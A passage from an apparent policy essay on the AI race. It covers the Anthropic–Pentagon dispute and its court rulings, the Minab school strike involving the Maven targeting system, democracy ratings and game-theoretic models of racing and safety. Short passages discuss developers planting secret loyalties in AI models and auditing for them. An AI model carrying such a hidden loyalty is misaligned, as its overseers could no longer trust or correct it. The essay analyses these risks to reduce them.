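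Armies in 2026 still consist mostly of people, so the two routes that need robot forces are further off than autocratisation, which needs less new hardware. Software can already sort through communications, draft propaganda and replace office staff, and a government could defend each step on grounds of efficiency or national security.

To reduce the risk, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier AI with several stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

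### What Amodei thinks democracies should forbid

In January 2026, Amodei discussed some of these dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

Amodei names four tools that a government could use for oppression: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI strategist that he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He completely rules out mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda against a country's own people, and he wants legal limits on AI surveillance. He finds autonomous weapons and AI strategists harder to judge, because a democracy might need them to defend itself. His main worry about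 them is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reviewed the essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He called it good in many respects and came away slightly more positive about Anthropic, though he had major objections. Other critics accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition.

Amodei's two absolute bans also protect only a democracy's own citizens, and the same essay supports using AI to weaken autocracies from inside. A government that built persuasive AI for use abroad would have most of what it needed to use it at home. Someone must also enforce the essay's rule, and the Pentagon soon objected to Anthropic taking any part in enforcing it.

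### Anthropic against the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what happened next. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address.

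On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

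Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws on March 3. The next morning his negotiator wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

#### Two courts

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and had denied it due process. The government's entire written case was a four-page memo, dated after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. In the memo, the government warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon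 had deployed it. The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Much of the difference between this ruling and Lin's came from the wording of the laws. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law before the appeals court covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority decided that this law didn't require bad intent and depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't alter a deployed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

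The appeals court said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at people who subvert systems by deception, and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Any replacement supplier would face the same threat if it refused the Pentagon's terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that a protection against foreign spies could be used to coerce American suppliers.

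Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

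#### How well the checks worked

Anthropic sued the president's administration, made it give its reasons and won a ruling against it six months after the ban. A Chinese company in the same position could expect nothing like that. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record of the appeal, lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former military leaders, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

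But judges tend to defer to the executive in wartime. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". Advocates of a lead mainly cite the threat from a dangerous rival, and that same threat might make courts most deferential when AI gives a president the most power.

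Congress moved more slowly, but by late July a defence bill included language to stop the Pentagon from designating American companies as risks because they declined contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Press coverage made the dispute public, but the Pentagon then cited Anthropic's dealings with the press in its memo as evidence that the company was hostile.

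The case doesn't show that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits and that a supplier shouldn't add its own. There is a democratic argument for that, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Neither court had to decide how far the government may use AI for surveillance or killing.

The case also shows how little a contract can do to limit how a military uses AI. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a violation only if someone told it. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have changed which company supplied the AI more than what the military could do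 with it.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If each target took two hours to review, 250 people would need a full working day to review 1,000. Planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war, but that pace leaves little time to notice a mistake.

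On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Trump publicly blamed Iran. A Bloomberg investigation later cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Trump, summarises these findings, but its headline names only AI as a cause.

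Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A human decision is a weak safeguard if the person has little time and an old picture of the target. It also lets everyone involved shift responsibility, since the supplier can say that an officer approved the strike and the officer can say that the system and the intelligence supported it.

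The press did the most to establish what happened. In July, CNN revealed that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). That month, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish its findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon still hadn't published them by November 26, nearly nine months after the strike, according to Newsweek. By contrast, after American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the Pentagon published a redacted report of about 3,000 pages within seven months and disciplined 16 people.

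Courts played almost no part. American judges rarely hear suits from foreigners over military strikes, so the families in Minab had no equivalent of Anthropic's lawsuit. This supports the earlier doubt that a democracy's institutions protect people outside it.

The public evidence doesn't establish how much AI contributed to the mistake, or whether people working without it would have spared the school. In 1999, without modern AI, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used outdated maps. The Minab strike is stronger evidence about accountability than about the effects of AI. The Pentagon had cut the staff who protect civilians while relying more on software, and months later the public knew the likely causes mostly through leaks.

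### How healthy American democracy is

Outside ratings suggest that the checks on American presidents were weakening before AI could do most of the government's work. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries using the judgements of several thousand experts. Its 2026 report moved the United States from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy", a category for countries that hold free elections but have weaker limits on their leaders. The country had been in the higher category for more than fifty years. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, lowered its score for the United States from 94 out of 100 for 2010 to the low 80s in the 2020s, though it still rates the country "Free".

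These ratings depend partly on opinion. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little democratic decline worldwide up to 2020, so experts may have grown more pessimistic. That is a reason to be cautious about small changes in the ratings, though it doesn't refute the later American downgrade.

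Freedom House gives China about 9 points out of 100, so a comparison of the United States and China today still supports the premise that a democracy would be the better holder of the lead. But advocates want a lead that lasts, so the holder's future government matters at least as much as its present one. A president could also use the lead itself to weaken the institutions that Freedom House and similar organisations rate.

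### Companies as holders of the lead

In practice, the American lead belongs to companies, whose executives decide how to train the models and who gets the best ones. *The Adolescence of Technology* counts AI companies among the possible threats, and Amodei, who runs one, admits this is awkward. Companies have expertise, data centres and, in some cases, daily contact with tens of millions of people. A company's leaders would also be well placed to plant a secret loyalty in its models, because they control the training.

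Anthropic's structure gives the public little say. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) describes a trust that elects most of the board and whose trustees may not directly own company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their company. This protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to cut back on safety, but it also prevents outside shareholders from overruling the founders if the founders misuse their position.

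Companies and governments can restrain each other, as they did in the dispute over Claude, when Anthropic resisted a government demand and the government refused to let a supplier set its rules. But neither side was trying to give the public more control, and this check would disappear if a company and a president agreed on a dangerous use.

### What the premise depends on

A democracy would be a safer holder of a decisive lead only if other people could still stop its leaders once they had it. The first requirement is for Congress to limit AI surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons by law, because a promise to allow "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the laws behind it. These limits would bind every supplier, including those that wouldn't object to such uses on their own. Buying from several companies protects the government if one of them secretly controls the systems it supplies,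 but without such laws it also lets officials choose the company least likely to question how its AI is used.

The military would also need AI that refuses to help anyone seize power, including the president and the company that trained it. The Pentagon has a serious objection to models that refuse orders. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation. One answer would be to limit such refusals to a short public list of acts, such as using force against Americans without legal authority or interfering in an election, and to test the refusals before deployment. Auditors independent of the president and the company could then check the models for hidden loyalties.

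Someone outside the executive would also need to see how the government used its AI. The government could keep secret records that officials couldn't alter and show them to inspectors, judges and members of both parties in Congress, without publishing anything useful to China. Wider access conflicts with keeping the lead, because each person who has it could leak information. Letting outsiders inspect the records and use the system under supervision would be safer than giving them copies of the model.

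These safeguards would have to exist before the lead became decisive, since reforms as slow as those that followed the FBI and phone-records scandals could come too late.

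## How a race changes the incentive to be careful

Safeguards take time to build, whether they protect against a president who misuses AI or against AI that its developers can't control. A country in a race loses ground while it builds them. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a long enough lead can pause without falling behind. Mathematical models of AI races partly support him. A longer lead usually allows more caution, but so does a less hostile rival, and some policies that lengthen the lead also make the rival more hostile.

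### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 builds a safe and profitable AI 70% of the time and causes a disaster the other 30%.

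Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures *enmity*. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but some officials may think that way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

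Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. The follower can still win by taking fewer precautions, as long as its safety is lower than the leader's by more than d. Its choice is as follows:

- If it overtakes, its safety must be just under s − d, where s is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff is therefore about s − d.
- If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).

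The follower prefers to overtake when s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to d/e, or up to 1 if d is larger than e, without being overtaken. Choosing less would only increase its own risk, and choosing more would lead the follower to overtake it with fewer precautions. The leader therefore chooses d/e, and the chance of disaster is 1 − d/e, or zero if d is larger than e.

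| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

A longer lead and lower enmity both reduce the risk, so a policy that increases both the lead and enmity reduces the risk only if the lead grows by a larger percentage. If tighter chip controls double the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk falls from 60% to 50%. If the controls extend the lead only to 0.3 and raise enmity to 0.9, the risk rises to 67%.

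Although the paper gives both teams the same enmity, only the follower's enters the calculation. In a race that America leads, it therefore matters how bad an American victory would look to China. Offering China a share of the benefits would help American developers to be careful, while talk of using AI to weaken autocracies from inside would make it harder for them.

The model expresses a lead as a fraction of the speed a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If complete safety would delay a developer by two years, the American lead of six to nine months is between 0.25 and 0.375. At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is then 63 to 75%. If complete safety would take only six extra months, the same lead is enough for complete safety at any level of enmity in the model. Aschenbrenner's example of a six-month pause was close to this second case. The value of a lead depends heavily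 on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, and nobody knows how long that is.

### Knowing more about the rival

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know how far ahead or behind they are. Their model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Risk always falls as μ rises, because when μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and cutting corners helps a team relatively little. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

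| What each team knows | Risk if μ = 2, e = 1 | Risk if μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help it win, so it is more cautious. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it has to cut corners to stay ahead.

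Adding teams usually increases the danger. With public capabilities, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favoring lines of research in which skipping precautions gains little.

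In their model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and reproduce the d/e result as the limiting case without it. They call a race more *decisive* when a small difference in score has a larger effect on the chance of winning, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. With their decisiveness parameter at 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. In the case they plot, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private when the parameter is above roughly 6. Below that it is safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and close rivals gain less by cutting corners.

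Both models have each team choose its safety once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time, which is more realistic for AI because a developer makes many decisions about safety over the years. In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its progress until release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break an understanding to go slowly. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. Openness could still be dangerous near the end of a close race, when there may be no time left to respond.

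### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

In the basic model, a tie is the worst case, since a state with no lead takes no precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a tie isn't always the worst case if states can wait until they understand a technology better. A follower that is moderately hostile, or far behind, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile and fairly capable follower cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

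A policy of keeping China several months behind could encourage it to be less careful. A hostile rival at that distance might be too far behind to win by being careful but close enough to win by taking risks. If it were much further behind, it might give up on winning with its own AI, but it would then have more reason to consider sabotage or war.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire through *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state can deploy a powerful AI system with a 20% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance. It thinks the powerful system's military value justifies up to 10 percentage points of extra risk, so it deploys the weaker one. Researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 12%. The state switches, and the chance of disaster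 rises from 5% to 12%. If researchers had reduced the powerful system's risk to 4%, the state would also have switched, but the chance of disaster would have fallen.

Partial progress on safety is most worrying when governments are holding back a system because it is dangerous. If they would deploy it anyway, any safety improvement helps.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The models so far are mostly about how careful a racer will be, not whether states would choose to race at all if each could hold back. Many advocates of racing see that choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. On this view, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both held back. If AI is like this, a promise to hold back is worthless unless it can be enforced, because each side would gain by breaking it.

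The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe is better known as a *stag hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, and the other then gets nothing. Cooperation can last without anyone enforcing it, but a hunter who expects the other to leave should leave first. *Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and argues that a stag hunt is the better description.

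Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how one game turns into the other. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose between normal development and acceleration, which gives less priority to reducing risks. One of them will certainly build AGI. The first to do so gets A, and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost, c, for the added danger of catastrophe. One country's expected payoffs are:

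| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game. It has two equilibria: both countries hold back, or both accelerate. In either one, neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

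For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25. Accelerating then gains a country 0.25 × 80 = 20.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Holds back alone | 30 | 10 |

In the first case, a country whose rival is holding back gains 10 by accelerating. In the second it loses 10.

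The game depends on how likely a government thinks loss of control is and how bad it thinks that would be. Suppose it thinks that losing control of AI would be a loss of 200 on this scale. It is then in a stag hunt if it believes that accelerating raises the chance of losing control by more than 10 percentage points. If it thinks the loss would be only 80, no worse than coming second instead of first, the threshold rises to 25 points. If it thinks the loss would be 1,000, the threshold falls to 2 points. Two officials who agree on the odds of a catastrophe could therefore disagree about whether to race because they differ on how bad it would be.

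A country that believes in the danger has reason to hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In RAND's model, holding back is the better choice when that confidence exceeds the gain from accelerating divided by the danger, c. If the gain is 20, a country must be about 67% confident when c is 30, but only about 33% confident when c is 60. When c is below 20, accelerating is better however confident the country is, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Better ways to verify what a rival is doing would therefore help most when both sides already think the danger is fairly large.

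Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. In any round where nobody builds AGI, the countries collect ordinary returns from their AI. If careful development earns better ordinary returns, countries may hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing for AGI is worth 10 more than holding back, as in the first case above, and each country commits to one policy until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development needs to earn only about 1.1 more per round to make holding back worthwhile. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 10 more per round, so restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer.

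### Once the race is under way

Tan (2025) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous shared danger doesn't deter racing. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. It costs 10 to deploy and has a 50% chance of being safe, and each side loses 200 if it goes wrong. Deploying first is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. Letting the rival deploy is worth −100, because a disaster harms both sides. A rational government therefore deploys a system that it expects to do more harm than good, a situation Tan calls the "suicide region". If the loss is 2,000 instead, the payoffs are −960 and −1,000, so deploying first is still better by 40.

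This result is compatible with RAND's. In the right-hand column of RAND's payoff table, where the rival accelerates, both payoffs include c, so its size doesn't affect the choice there either. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy an equally risky system if the other side waits. If the rival might also wait, the size of the disaster does affect the choice. The models therefore support opposite choices for a government that is certain its rival will race and one that isn't. American advocates have often treated it as certain that China will race, without much evidence.

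Tan also shows how concern for safety can speed up a race. If a government thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has 50%, then by its own estimate, going first reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That adds 20 to the value of going first if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and 200 if it would mean a loss of 2,000. The more a government or company fears catastrophe, the more it wants to go first, provided it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Tan finds versions of this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose competing companies can't all be the most careful.

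Anthropic's comparison of American and Chinese safety testing gives America a reason to stay ahead, which is that its developers are more careful. But acting on that reason intensifies the race, so it is sound only if American developers would still be more careful than Chinese ones under the extra competition.

One remedy in Tan's model is for the winner to share the benefits of safe AGI. In the first example, if the loser received 40% of those benefits, deploying and waiting would both be worth −80, so there would be no advantage in going first. Sharing would work for much the same reason that lower enmity works in the basic model, but the loser would have to believe that the winner would share.

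### Whether a leader would use its lead to slow down

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing to make superintelligence safe and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. It concludes that a pause can be in a state's own interest. Two members of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

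They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Their model considers two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. If the harm is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefits, the first threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8, so a mutual pause becomes possible at about half as much harm.

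Suppose the cost is 2 and one state has a lead large enough that it would win 90% of the time if both raced or both paused. The leader pauses whatever the follower does. The follower races, because pausing would leave it almost no chance of winning, and it overtakes the paused leader about a third of the time. The overall risk of catastrophe is therefore about 5%. Evenly matched states would face no risk if they trusted each other and a 15% risk if they didn't. In this example, a long lead makes the leader careful without any agreement, but it also gives the follower a reason to reject one.

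Fudenberg and Koh's model more directly supports the idea that a lead leaves room for safety. In the model, disaster becomes possible when the best AI exceeds a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. Suppose both companies' profits grow by 20% a year if they race, while safety research can keep up with development at 60% of full speed. Their profits would grow 8 percentage points more slowly at the safe speed, so both are better off staying at that speed if racing carries a risk of disaster of more than about 8% a year.

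In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or *pacing*, which means limiting their speed so that safety can keep up, can be an equilibrium. When the risk is high, pacing can still be an equilibrium, but racing at full speed cannot. In the pacing strategy they study, the leading company advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The rival races the whole time. A leader following this strategy uses up its lead, which a government that wants a permanent advantage may refuse to do.

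*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a little experimental evidence. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more but increased the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% had no significant effect on how often people chose unsafe development.

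The strongest pattern in the results was that players were more likely to take the risk after their opponent had. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but after two safe choices this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these comparisons in advance. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game provides little evidence about how people would act if a disaster would hurt both sides. A laboratory game also can't show whether AI companies use a lead to work on safety, which has to be judged from their record.

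### What the models leave out

In most of these models, a team can always make its AI safer by slowing down. That may be wrong if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, because extra months might add very little safety. *Against racing to AGI* describes a further argument from supporters of racing, that safety researchers need advanced systems both to study and to help with their research. If so, slowing development also slows safety research, and a pause improves safety less than the models suggest.

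The basic model also assumes that each team must give up some speed to make its own system safer. In practice, a company that finds a better way to control its models can publish it, and its rivals can use it without losing the time that the research took. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Sharing safety research could also lead to risk compensation, where a partial improvement persuades a government to deploy something it had been holding back.

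In the basic model, teams may not know one another's strength, but they don't bluff about their own, as real governments do. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet Union's arsenal of long-range missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would give up if they thought they were far behind. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A Chinese company that exaggerated its progress to impress investors, or an American one that did so to win government money, could similarly speed up a race that its own country might lose.

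RAND's model treats each country as a single decision-maker, but several American companies are competing with one another as well as with China. In the basic model, the leader's safety depends on its distance from the next team, whatever country that team is in. Suppose the leading American company is 0.4 ahead of the best Chinese developer but only 0.1 ahead of another American company. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 80%, compared with 20% if the Chinese developer were the nearest rival. OpenAI was close behind Anthropic when Mythos Preview appeared, and chip controls on China would not widen a gap like that. To use a national lead for safety, the American government would have to make its companies slow down together, through regulation, a merger or an agreement.

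Finally, the models usually assume that leaders judge the danger correctly. In the RAND example where c is 30, both countries would do best by holding back. But if one government underestimates the danger and thinks c is 10, it sees a prisoner's dilemma and accelerates. Even if the other government judges the danger correctly, its best choice is to accelerate too once it expects its rival to do so.

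## What competition has done to company safety and public rules

Since 2023, AI companies have loosened some of their safety promises, and the US government has repealed or fought several sets of AI rules. The race models would predict both. But an American AI company faces pressure from Chinese developers, from American competitors who are usually closer behind, and from investors and executives who would dislike regulation even if China had no AI industry. All these pressures favor fewer precautions, so a weaker safety policy doesn't by itself show that rivalry between states weakened it.

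When someone names a rival as the reason for a decision, that is some evidence that competition drove it, but people in Washington have reasons to name China whether or not they are worried about it. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Timing and consistency are better tests. A decision made before a Chinese advance can't be a response to it. If a government argues against regulation because it fears China's progress, the same fear should show in its decisions on chip exports.

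### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company will do as its models become able to cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, for example, a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon is rated "High", and OpenAI promises to add safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

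The framework also has a clause on "marginal risk" that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

The clause has some logic when the risk is misuse. Suppose 100 people want help making a known pathogen, and OpenAI's safeguards stop all but two of them. Dropping the safeguards would help 98 more people. But if another company had released an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 90 of the 100 used it, dropping OpenAI's safeguards would help at most ten more. The same logic doesn't work for loss of control, because two badly controlled systems are more dangerous than one. The clause covers self-improving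 AI as well as biology and hacking, although its condition about overall risk should make it hard to use for self-improving AI.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Its last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but not from becoming the second least careful. If every company adopted the same clause, all of them could end up only slightly more careful than the worst one. A developer in any country can trigger the clause. A Chinese company could easily do so, because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards, but so could an American company.

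Anthropic has changed its promises more. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how an exception in that policy grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could loosen them if any other developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

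In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned the most demanding future ones, including protection against theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as having moved from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones to weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

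Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a very costly pause.

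Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on ambiguous test results, "an anti-regulatory political climate", and requirements that no company could easily meet alone. Its post doesn't mention China, but rivalry between states matters to the last two reasons. American politicians often cite China when they argue against regulation, and the threat of theft by foreign states makes safety more expensive. The strictest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services, is "currently not possible" according to a RAND report that Anthropic quotes, and would probably need government help.

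The current policy, from July 2026, applies Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead to a company. Anthropic promises that if it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. One sign of a highly capable model is that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's October findings suggest that such acceleration may not be far off.

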